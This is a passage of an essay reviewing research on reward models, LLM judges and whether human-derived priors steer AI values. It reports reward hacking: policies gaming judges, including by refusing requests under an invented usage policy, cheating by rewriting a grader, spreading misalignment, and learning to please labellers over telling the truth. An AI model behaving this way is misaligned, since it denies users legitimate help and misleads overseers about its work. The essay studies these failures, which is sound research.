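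Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Sometimes true accuracy doesn't rise at all. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems against judges that didn't have the correct answers. In one pairing, the judge accepted 57 per cent of the policy's answers to new problems before training and 91 per cent afterwards, while true accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. None of the twelve pairings gained more than 4 percentage points in true accuracy on average. The larger policy gained about 5 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, so in its case the problem was the judge. In a typical wrong answer that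 a judge accepted, every step was correct except the final sum, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is more optimistic. It found that inexpensive, error-prone judges often train a policy about as well as costly ones. The disagreement is partly about the kind of error. Random errors do little harm, but a judge that regularly gives incomplete answers full credit teaches the policy to write them.

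Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's design with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating a 70-billion-weight model's scores as the truth. The best achievable true gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. They used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, so the law has yet to be tested with real policy training.

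Most of these experiments treat a better model's scores as the truth, but that model can be fooled too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against judges that reason before scoring. The trained models also scored very well with the larger model used as the gold standard. They did this by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a different test and had played no part in training.

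### Evaluators with the same ancestors

A policy and its evaluator often come from the same base model, or from base models trained on much of the same text. If both have learned the same false claim, the policy will produce it and the evaluator will reward it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this in models used to grade factual answers. These judges accept a wrong answer when it matches the one they would have given, so they overrate weaker models, especially those from their own developer.

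*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such favouritism extends. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The paper therefore introduced a similarity measure that removes chance agreement and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Nine judges then marked the answers of 39 models.

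Judge models gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects ability, since good models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a much bigger Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model scored 10 points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across 130 models, more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

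Whether such an error spreads in training depends on both the evaluator and the policy being trained. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies this in a toy network of about 100,000 weights. Training amplified a bad habit when the network tended to show it on the questions where the evaluator would accept it, and suppressed it otherwise. So an evaluator with many errors may be fairly safe for a policy that makes different ones.

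An obvious remedy is to use several evaluators. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the evaluators need to be. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text the model reads. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models on the same preferences, again varying the seed, and used these to pick the best of many summaries.

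| Evaluator | Share of picks that beat the unoptimised policy |
|---|---|
| Five reward models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |
| Five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds only | 87.3% |
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |

Some of a reward model's errors come from chance variation in its pretraining run, and averaging over several runs removes part of them. But all five runs used the same collection of text, and the reward models all learned from the same labels, so errors from those sources remained. In one preference dataset, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After a policy was trained against the five reward models together, about half of its answers were lists.

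A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of $k$ is worth, if the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as between Google's own Gemini judges. Nine such judges provide as much evidence as 2.1 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above 2.4. The correlation between a leading judge and one with downloadable weights was only 0.07. A panel that mixes the two kinds is therefore much more independent, but it isn't always more accurate, since some of its members are worse judges.

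In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that a model can learn to share its judge's doubt about correct answers. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and rewarded only answers that a judge considered almost certainly right. Among the 750 training questions, a Llama model correctly answered twelve about capitals of former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. On questions outside the training set, the trained Llama refused to name 98 per cent of the former capitals it had known before. It still gave Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan, but no longer gave Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire.

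Llama still had the knowledge it refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94 per cent of the capitals it had previously refused to name. In a separate test with a more lenient grader, changing only the twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5 to 90 per cent. A majority vote of five judges did no better than a single judge, because all five were uncertain in the same way.

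The judge's verdicts on individual facts, right or wrong, hardly carried over to new questions. Its leaning on a whole kind of question did carry over, and the policy's version was more extreme than the judge's. If the same holds for values as for capitals, a policy will pick up an evaluator's general leanings much more easily than its detailed knowledge.

Developers could choose an evaluator that started from a different model than the policy, but the policy may then perform worse. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that policies trained with PPO did much worse with such reward models, even when the reward models scored well on tests of evaluators.

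### Drives with their own senses

A person's innate drives have a different origin from the thoughts they evaluate and have their own inputs, such as the signals from an empty stomach. People can talk themselves into believing that they have eaten enough, but they will still be hungry. A judge from the same model family as the policy offers less protection, since whatever made a bad argument seem plausible to the policy may have the same effect on the judge.

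But an independent evaluator can still be wrong, and junk food exploits an error in taste. A company that tries hundreds of recipes and keeps the one people eat most of is running best-of-$n$ with taste as the reward model. Sales go up, and past some point the customers' health goes down. A thorough search is enough to cause this, even if the cortex doesn't share the tongue's mistake. Food companies can search far more thoroughly than any forager could.

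Addictive drugs are worse because they act directly on the reward circuitry, bypassing the senses. The closest equivalent in AI is a policy that can rewrite the program that grades it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this kind in which a small model ended up cheating in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems.

Having many drives gives people some protection. Fullness and nausea limit how much sweet food a person eats, much as a varied panel limits the harm from one bad judge. This protection is weaker against a drug that acts where the drives' signals come together. A learned value keeps most people from trying heroin, so in this case the learned evaluator protects the innate one.

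### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned evaluator. A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. Neither is pretrained on text, so neither can inherit a bias toward freedom or love.

Somebody still has to decide what to check. A Lean proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not capture the intended problem. Unit tests tend to be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. For 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks, the attack found a program that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Checkers that compare final answers tend to be too strict. Of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected, 38.5 per cent were correct, and most of these used an unexpected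 notation, format or language. One policy learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

These are priors of a sort, but narrow ones. A test that accepts any working program doesn't constrain the program's style, which therefore depends largely on the policy's pretraining.

### Learning from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues tested how much the reward itself contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on a standard maths test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models trained with the same unrelated rewards improved little or got worse.

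A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model or from the training procedure. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. They argued that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model often reasoned in the style of computer code, which happened to suit the test.

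Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames this contamination for the unreliable results, and on a clean test only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that the training triggers recall of memorised answers, and tries to identify the layers where this happens. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly disagrees. Its training data didn't overlap with Qwen's, and it attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's answers are.

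On any of these explanations, the reward drew out something the model had learned in pretraining, whether a style of reasoning or the answers themselves. Yue and Vance provide cleaner evidence. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own untrained samples agreed on, without an answer key or a judge. On new questions, it scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the answer key. A well-informed grader's knowledge corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred.

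That was short training on factual recall, where practice can't teach a model a capital it has never read about. Longer training needs outside information, because models that train for long on their own majority answers become increasingly sure of their mistakes. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps. Adding a Lean check on the majority answer worked almost as well as training on the true answers. So automatic checks do contribute something, at least by preventing a model's prior from reinforcing itself.

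Most of this evidence also comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### When gaming a reward spreads

Training a policy on a reward it can cheat may change more than its behaviour on the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. According to the survey, once models are large enough and training is intense enough, they learn more than isolated tricks.

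The smaller experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review had mixed results. Researchers fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat. In another study, training a small Llama model with faulty maths rewards cut its score on general science questions from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent. But when unit tests accepted some wrong programs, the policy's accuracy on other problems didn't fall, and the number of wrong programs the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 steps.

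Wider effects of this kind are consistent with the finding that rewards draw out what pretraining supplied, and may even depend on it. In ordinary writing, people who cheat on tests tend to do other dishonest things, so a network that learned from such writing may represent these behaviours close together. Rewarding one would then make the others more likely, even though no judge or labeller approved of them. If this hypothesis is right, rewarding a model for exploiting a loophole in a unit test can bring out attitudes that the test's author never thought about.

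### The mix in late 2026

Outsiders can't say how much of the leading labs' training relies on learned scores rather than automatic checks, because the labs don't publish the proportions. The research literature shows only the direction of change. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes a move from automatic checks in maths and code towards judges with rubrics in fields where nobody can define a single right answer. DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, were trained with both automatic checks and rubric-based judges.

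Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that learned scores are hard to replace altogether because developers use preferences when there is no correct answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Lambert also notes that companies keep this part of training closed, so nobody outside can check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its labellers received.

Even exact figures for computing time wouldn't show how much each kind of reward shapes a model's values. In Yue and Vance's experiment, twelve verdicts among 750 questions were enough to stop a whole category of answers. A brief phase of training on tone or refusals could likewise affect a chatbot's values more than months of training on mathematics.

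## The argument that human priors end up steering the AI

A dozen verdicts could stop a whole category of answers only because the model already treated capitals of former states as one kind of thing. An optimistic argument about AI values depends on the same sort of generalisation. If a few human judgements spread along concepts that a network learned from human writing, they may spread roughly where people would want them to. The argument has four premises:

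1. In people, learned concepts supply most of the content of values, and innate drives supply the sign, marking some concepts as good and others as bad.
2. A reward model reads its scores off concepts that a network learned from human text.
3. Where its labels run out, the reward model generalises along those concepts.
4. A policy trained against the reward model takes up the resulting values.

If all four hold, human priors steer the AI much as they steer a person.

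Nobody seems to have defended the argument in exactly this form. Millidge comes closest, arguing that human values are mostly linguistic concepts absorbed from a culture and only loosely tied to drives, and that a network trained on similar text should form similar concepts. Millidge also notes that adding a small layer to a language model is enough to make a useful reward model, which suggests that the language model already contains most of what judging requires. But Millidge is much less sure that reinforcement learning will attach a policy to the right concepts, and treats the policy's tendency to exploit the reward model's mistakes as a separate unsolved problem.

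Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose base their argument on developers' control over AI rather than on the brain. Their essay, which Byrnes (2023) answers in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They argue that parents have to shape a child from outside, with role models and with rewards that suit the child's innate drives, whereas developers can read and edit every weight in a network. They add that values can't be very complicated, since children learn them within a few years.

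None of this requires drives to supply only the sign, or pretraining to steer the AI. Pope and Belrose write that "we are the innate reward system" for AIs, but Belrose explained in the comments on Byrnes's reply that this just means developers update the network's circuitry directly. A developer with terrible values would also update it directly.

### Approval reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes describes an innate drive he calls approval reward, which he thinks does far more than assign a positive or negative value. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If your friend seems pleased, you get a reward, and if your friend seems displeased, you get a punishment. The signal then generalises to times when your friend is absent and you only imagine what they would think. Byrnes suspects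 this happens thousands of times a day.

The reward functions that programmers write for AI agents nearly always respond to what the agent does. Approval reward also responds to a person's own thoughts, because imagining a friend's reaction to a plan is enough to trigger it. Byrnes contrasts this with an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want someone to notice it following the rule, and to cheat when nobody can. A person with approval reward can take pride in following the rule even when nobody is watching.

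Byrnes also uses approval reward to explain long-term plans. An eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never experienced the rewards of being one. Herd would say that the critic has attached value to the idea of being a doctor. On Byrnes's account, the student gets a reward today from telling friends about the plan or imagining their admiration.

If Byrnes is right, culture still largely supplies the content of people's values, because approval reward makes people want whatever their friends and heroes admire. He gives the example of people who take highly paid jobs in order to give the money away. Most people used to assume they were lying about the reason, but the practice has become more common, probably because a community now admires it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he also imagines someone who is proud of an encyclopedic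 knowledge of Disney princesses. They may have picked up the interest from the cool older kids at school, or they may have loved the films first and gradually made that love part of their self-image.

The premise needs amending because drives do more than assign a positive or negative sign. Approval reward also determines whose concepts of good and bad a learner adopts. A child copies the people the child admires and ignores many others, while a language model in pretraining learns to predict text from everyone in its training data.

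An AI might not need human innate drives if it can copy the preferences that result from them. Byrnes points out that the reward in chatbot training approximates adults' preferences, not their innate drives. For example, a reward model that scores jokes captures something like an adult's sense of humour rather than the circuit behind laughter. This helps the optimists' case, since developers can start from adult preferences without knowing how evolution produced them. Byrnes says he might even agree that reward models capture those preferences well.

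A reward model copies only what certain labellers preferred at a certain time, whereas approval reward keeps adjusting a person's values as their friends and heroes change. Byrnes accepts that chatbots behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, since they learned from people who have it, but he says he can't tell whether this would last as chatbots become more capable.

Byrnes isn't certain that the drive itself would still work in a very powerful agent. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, and an agent that could never be caught might have no such thought to restrain it. But he also notes that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though a cartoon character can't catch them.

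All of this depends on a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus that Byrnes inferred largely from behaviour and general principles of brain function. Still, the evidence that mice have a drive to seek company makes some innate social reward likely, whatever its exact form.

### Which humans are in the text

A network pretrained on text learns about cruelty, bluffing and sales patter as well as kindness. It can't predict a novel, for example, without some understanding of the villain. So pretraining alone teaches a network about many kinds of characters but gives it no reason to favor any of them.

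The usual reply is that the training text makes many evaluators easy to learn, and labellers' comparisons select among them. A labeller who prefers a patient answer to a sneering one doesn't have to explain patience, because the network already represents it. This is a good reply when labellers notice the difference between two characters. But a con man and an honest adviser can give the same answer to most questions, and comparisons of those answers can't favour either character.

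Byrnes adds that a pretrained model produces a given kind of text because it predicts that text, whereas people imitate others because they want to. He thinks brains keep expectations and desires cleanly separate. Belrose disagrees, arguing that people mix up their beliefs and desires all the time. Whoever is right about brains, fine-tuning a reward model has to turn knowledge of what people call good into a preference for it, which the knowledge alone doesn't guarantee.

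Text also records what people say more fully than what they do. Millidge sees this as an opportunity, because developers could train an AI on the values people profess and leave out the drives that often defeat those values. But people profess things for many reasons, including showing off, and a network trained on their writing learns those habits too.

The differences between base models are more of a problem for the idea of a single human prior than for the claim that the priors are human. The Llama-based reward model scores "freedom" highly and the Gemma-based one scores "love" highly, and both are values that people hold deeply. A preference that no group of people holds would be a bigger problem for the argument, and reward models' tendency to score common words higher may be a mild example.

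*What Values May an AI Learn?* considers how large such differences could be. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. This is plausible for trees, which form an obvious cluster in the world. The concepts of love, laughter and perhaps kindness may be harder to form for a mind that lacks the human circuitry behind them. A network might then classify things mostly by its own concepts, and an evaluator trained on top of it could become a messy collection of patterns that happens to fit the labels.

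A language model has to predict what people write when they use the word "kindness", so it must have learned something close to the concept. Fine-tuning could still attach the reward score to a neighbouring concept that fits the labels equally well.

### From one's own pain to another's

Empathy is a good test of whether an evaluator generalises along concepts, because the evaluator learns from one's own pain and another person's pain is a new case. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge explains why the two would overlap. A brain that stored "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" as separate ideas would have to do the same for every action and feeling, which would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. Using one concept of pain for everybody avoids this. Dislike of one's own pain then extends to other people's, even if the underlying reward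 is purely selfish.

The theory predicts more empathy for those who resemble us. People do empathise more with members of their own group, and their empathy for other species falls with evolutionary distance. Rats will refuse to pull a lever that brings them food if it also shocks another rat. In conversation with Patel, Sutskever suggested a similar mechanism, in which people model others with the circuits they use for themselves because this is most efficient. He hopes that a sentient AI could come to care about sentient life in the same way.

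Byrnes (2024) replies in *Against empathy-by-default* with an analogy between tofu and feta. A child who loves tofu may feel positive about the first piece of feta it sees, since both are soft white cubes, but only until the first bite. Adults have separate opinions about the two foods, although their concepts of them still overlap. Byrnes thinks the same happens with "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu". Whenever Ahmed eats, I taste nothing and stay hungry, so my evaluator learns to tell the cases apart. He grants that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but doubts the feeling would last five minutes.

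A simple evaluator shows both effects. Suppose it gives each feature of a situation a weight, initially zero, and adds up the weights. Its reward is −1 when it feels pain itself and 0 when someone else does.

| | After learning from its own pain only | After learning from both |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "pain" | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Weight of "happening to me" | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Weight of "happening to someone else" | 0 | +0.33 |
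| Score for its own pain | −1 | −1 |
| Score for someone else's pain | −0.50 | 0 |

At first, half of the dislike spills over. Further experience removes the spillover completely, as Byrnes says it should. But "pain" keeps a negative weight, so the learner will still mind a little when it meets a case the feedback hasn't covered, perhaps an injured insect that it counts as neither itself nor someone else.

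Since adults do have empathy, Byrnes concludes that something innate must protect it. Millidge partly agreed when Byrnes raised the problem in the comments on the empathy essay. Millidge wrote that people lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience, and that where they keep it, the brain probably passes the signal to another mechanism, which checks whether the sufferer is a friend or an enemy and turns the signal into sympathy or gloating accordingly. Byrnes welcomed this but wanted to know how the mechanism works, since in his view most of the explanation would lie there.

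Millidge also cites a brain-scanning study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Their brains responded at first to members of both groups, then suppressed the response to the other group. Evolution can't have specified which group that was, so the adolescents must have learned which response to suppress. The initial response could have come from spillover or an innate drive.

### When someone else's happiness pays

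The tofu example assumes that Ahmed's enjoyment brings me nothing, but other people's moods often have consequences for us. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that a young animal in a very social species eats better when those around it are doing well, so ordinary feedback could strengthen its concern for them.

*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (*Psychological Science*, 2025) tested this kind of learning in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Participants won or lost money, and another person's mental states predicted which. For some participants, the other person's happiness predicted a gain, and for others it predicted a loss. The first group later reported more empathy for the person in new situations, and the values they had attached to the person's mental states influenced how generously they chose.

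This is secondary reinforcement with another person's happiness in place of a light or a tone. The carry-over to new situations helps the optimistic argument most, because it suggests that participants learned to value an abstract idea, the person being happy, and not just a particular smile. The difference between the groups could mean that matched outcomes increased empathy, that opposed outcomes reduced it, or both. The participants were adults who already had whatever social drives people are born with, so the experiments can't show that empathy would develop without those drives.

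Byrnes would also ask what happens after the payments stop. When he was a child, driving was dangerous and illegal for him, yet he started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. Likewise, he sees no reason why children who once depended on their parents' good mood should keep caring about it after they can support themselves. Repeating the measurements some weeks after the last payment would help answer this question.

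Feedback other than money also affects empathy. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* reports that watching very empathic or unempathic people changed both participants' ratings of others' pain and the response in their anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy. Michon, Packheiser and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents*, argue that rodents' sensitivity to one another's good moods may have selfish benefits, partly because approaching a contented animal can provide useful information. Feedback in ordinary life therefore both strengthens and weakens empathy, and Byrnes's reply is strongest where another's feelings make no difference to the learner.

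### An evaluator that never takes another bite

For a reward model, comparisons play the role of the first bite. If the model scores a bad answer highly because it resembles good ones, and a labeller rejects that answer, training moves their scores apart. Byrnes's reply applies at this stage, but the corrections stop once developers freeze the reward model. In the simple evaluator above, freezing after the first column would permanently leave the score for someone else's pain at −0.50.

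Training the policy doesn't repair this, because the policy has no separate reward signal that could contradict the reward model. So Byrnes's objection to empathy by default is a good one for brains, but it mostly fails for a frozen reward model in cases that its comparisons didn't cover.

That saves the third premise but makes it less comforting. A reward model has no pain of its own to generalise from, so it generalises from the labellers' verdicts. If they preferred answers that took a user's grief seriously, the reward model may extend that preference to answers about a grieving stranger or a dog. The low scores for words such as "homosexuals" may also be generalised from hostile answers that labellers rejected. Freezing the reward model preserves both kinds of generalisation.

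The spillover may also reach too far. Byrnes worries that an AI with human-like sympathy could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People have innate detectors for other people, such as faces, voices and ways of walking, yet they still disagree about whether flies deserve sympathy. A reward model would learn what deserves sympathy from text, including children's books in which teddy bears often have feelings.

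A commenter on Millidge's essay raised a different problem. When one agent models another's liking for chocolate, it may learn "it is good for me to eat chocolate" instead of "it is good when the other agent eats chocolate". If chocolate is limited, the first version leads to conflict. The same ambiguity affects the claim that an AI takes up human values. Human writing is full of people who want money and influence, and an AI could learn to want these things for itself without caring whether anyone else gets them.

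Several commenters also expected strong optimisation to remove any accidental empathy. Millidge replied that nearly any proxy of this kind would fail under enough optimisation pressure, and that the task is to limit that pressure. If the reward model is frozen, optimisation changes the policy but not any empathy the reward model has learned. The danger is that the policy learns to score highly without acquiring that empathy.

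### The thumbs-up button

In the comments on Byrnes's reply to Pope and Belrose, Sam Marks describes a model that learned in pretraining that human overseers have a thumbs-up button, and that pressing it determines the reward. During fine-tuning, the overseers press the button exactly when they are happy. Marks doesn't think it's obvious whether the model will come to value their happiness or the button, because both ideas are simple for a system that knows enough about the world. The human case doesn't reassure him much, since addiction looks like a human version of valuing the button.

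In that example the two aims earn the same reward, so the training data can't separate them and the model's priors determine which one it learns. Human text might help here, since it contains far more about making people happy than about buttons. But often the two aims earn different rewards. Suppose labellers reward any answer they believe, and they are right about 95 questions in 100. A policy that always gives the true answer earns the reward 95 times, while one that gives whatever the labeller believes earns it all 100 times. *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that a model that predicts its users already compares its answers with their beliefs, so the second policy is no harder to learn. Each lie that nobody catches then weakens any tendency towards honesty. A good prior can delay the model learning the second policy, but continued training works against that prior.

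In response to one version of the worry, Pope and Belrose argue that if a network were secretly planning to harm people, training would repurpose the idle circuitry. Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, and Belrose asks how he knows that it isn't being overwritten. Whoever is right, the argument doesn't apply to a desire for the thumbs-up button, which isn't idle because it earns the full reward throughout training.

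The better reply is that the policy starts out reasoning like the people in its training text. *What Values May an AI Learn?* deliberately analyses an evaluator trained from scratch, with no human-like prior, but allows that today's chatbots are mostly nice partly because of this starting point. It expects the starting point to matter less as reinforcement learning continues. Marks adds that a model can't value the button until it knows the button exists, so the problem could appear suddenly in more capable systems.

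The evidence so far supports a weaker version of the premise. Policies pick up broad tendencies from their evaluators, as the refusal to name former capitals showed. They also learn to score well with a judge without fully doing what it was meant to reward, as the medical model did with its half-met criteria. Training reinforces whatever behavior scored well, which matches the evaluator's values only where it was hard to score well in any other way.

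### Swapping one part at a time

To find out what does the steering, one can change a single part of the system and keep the rest.

| What changes | What stays the same | What happens | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | The labels | Llama- and Gemma-based reward models keep different leanings, though more comparisons narrow the gap | What the base model learned before it saw the labels |
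| The labels and training process | A Llama base | The rate of siding with a user's wrong answer nearly doubles from one developer's reward model to another's | The developer's choices |
| The learner, which has no language pretraining | A language model as evaluator | The NetHack agent learns to open doors and is less likely to kill its pet | The evaluator, with no help from the learner's own concepts |
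| Innate drives | A normal upbringing | Some people grow up with little concern for others | The drives, or whatever learns from them |

The base model and the labels both matter, and how much each contributes depends on the question. The NetHack agent is the clearest case for the optimistic argument, because the human content can only have come from the evaluator's choices. It is also the least typical case, since a chatbot's policy starts with concepts of its own.

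The human case is the hardest to interpret. Sociopaths from normal homes seem to show that innate drives matter, but psychopaths tend to have other problems, including recklessness, blunted emotion and difficulty learning from punishment. Millidge suggests that their learned evaluators work badly in general. If so, the swap has changed more than a drive for empathy.

Byrnes gives a cleaner example from chess. A program that gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss learns to evaluate positions in great detail. If the programmer swaps the two numbers, the program will learn to get itself checkmated, and its evaluations will be just as detailed. The reward function is tiny compared with what the program learns, but it determines the goal of that learning. One reader objected that a complete reversal is an extreme change and that a learner might tolerate smaller ones. That may be true, but the example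 still shows that a simple drive can have a large influence.

The formula for penalised training gives the same result for a chatbot. In the earlier example, the trained policy was 1.85 times as likely to give answer B as answer A. Reversing the sign of the score, without changing any concept in either network, makes it about 30 times as likely to give A as B. The optimists hold that a person's drives supply this sign. Labellers and the authors of written criteria supply it for a chatbot, so changing the labellers' instructions is the closest equivalent to altering a person's drives.

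### A simple brainstem and a clever cortex

In the interview with Sutskever, Patel wondered whether human emotions are an example of alignment success. They evolved long ago in a very different environment, and they still strongly guide people's actions. Patel's example was a directive from the brainstem to mate with somebody successful. The brainstem can't identify success in a modern city, but it still gets the cortex, which can, to pursue it.

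Sutskever didn't say whether this counts, and turned instead to his puzzle about how a genome can specify social desires at all. Earlier in the conversation, he had given reasons on both sides. He thought emotions serve people well in a changed world because they are simple, and simple things are useful in a very wide range of situations. But he also thought hunger guides people badly where food is abundant.

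The brainstem's directive to pursue success has steered the cortex remarkably well, since people recognise and pursue success in professions that no ancestor could have imagined. It has served reproduction, the result it was selected for, less consistently. The cortex adopted success as a goal in place of reproduction, so someone can devote their life to professional success and have no children.

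The closest AI counterpart to the brainstem is the set of human comparisons, together with the small layer that turns a reward model's hidden state into a score. Labellers may be unable to judge a policy's best work, just as the brainstem can't evaluate a career. They can label a few thousand easy cases and hope that the network learns to detect the same quality in hard ones. If this worked, the policy would remain helpful even in work its labellers couldn't follow. The counterpart of the childless careerist would be a policy that kept producing work labellers would have approved of, whether or not it helped anyone.

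Chatbot training adds a step where this can go wrong. In Byrnes's theory, the brain's learned predictors use concepts from the same cortex that does the planning. In the usual chatbot training, the labels attach to concepts inside the reward model, while the policy, a separate network, receives only the resulting score and has to learn what produced it. DeepSeek-V4 avoids the second network by evaluating its own answers. Its evaluator and planner therefore share concepts, as they do in a brain, but the evaluator has no hunger or pain to check its evaluations against.
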